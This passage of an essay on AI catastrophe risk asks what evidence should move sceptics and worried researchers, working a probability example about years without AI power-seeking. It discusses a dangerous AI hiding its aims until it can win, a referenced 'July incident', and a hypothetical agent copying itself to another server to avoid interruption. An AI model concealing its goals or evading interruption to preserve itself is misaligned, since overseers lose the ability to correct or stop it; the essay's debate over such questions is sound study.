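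It is hard to find prominent sceptics who have publicly raised a very low estimate of the risk of catastrophe and explained why, or concerned researchers who have stopped worrying altogether. Some may have changed their minds without announcing it, since people who have defended a position for years have reasons not to admit publicly that they have abandoned it.

### What would count in the sceptics' favour

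People worried about AI risk also need to say which observations would reduce their concern. An obvious candidate is a long period in which people use highly capable agents everywhere and the agents do not seek power they weren't given.

Years without a clear case of AI seeking power in ordinary work should reassure a concerned person more if they expected such cases to precede a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They think each year of widespread use has a 30% chance of producing a clear case if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Five years without a case should lower their estimate to about 4%, and ten years to just under 1%.

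Now suppose they expect a dangerous AI to hide its aims until it can win, and so put the yearly chance of a clear case at only 4% in the dangerous world. Ten quiet years would then lower their estimate only from 20% to 17%. Christiano, who expects weaker systems to fail visibly first, should find quiet years much more reassuring than Yudkowsky, who expects little useful warning. This makes Yudkowsky's position harder to test, though not therefore wrong, and a sceptic can fairly ask what would count against it before the catastrophe.

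Other results would support the sceptics' case. Accidents with AI agents might become less serious even as people use them more, as happened with jet engines. Researchers might find ways to read a model's aims directly, and find nothing worrying in models that could have hidden their aims in a test. Or AI might match people on every benchmark and still take decades to gain much influence, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

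Sceptics who explain the July incident as a security failure could make a similar commitment. They could say in advance how they would interpret an agent that, with all its safeguards in place and while doing routine work that involved no hacking, still copied itself to another server to avoid an interruption. If they would blame the sandbox again, no demonstration of this kind would persuade them.
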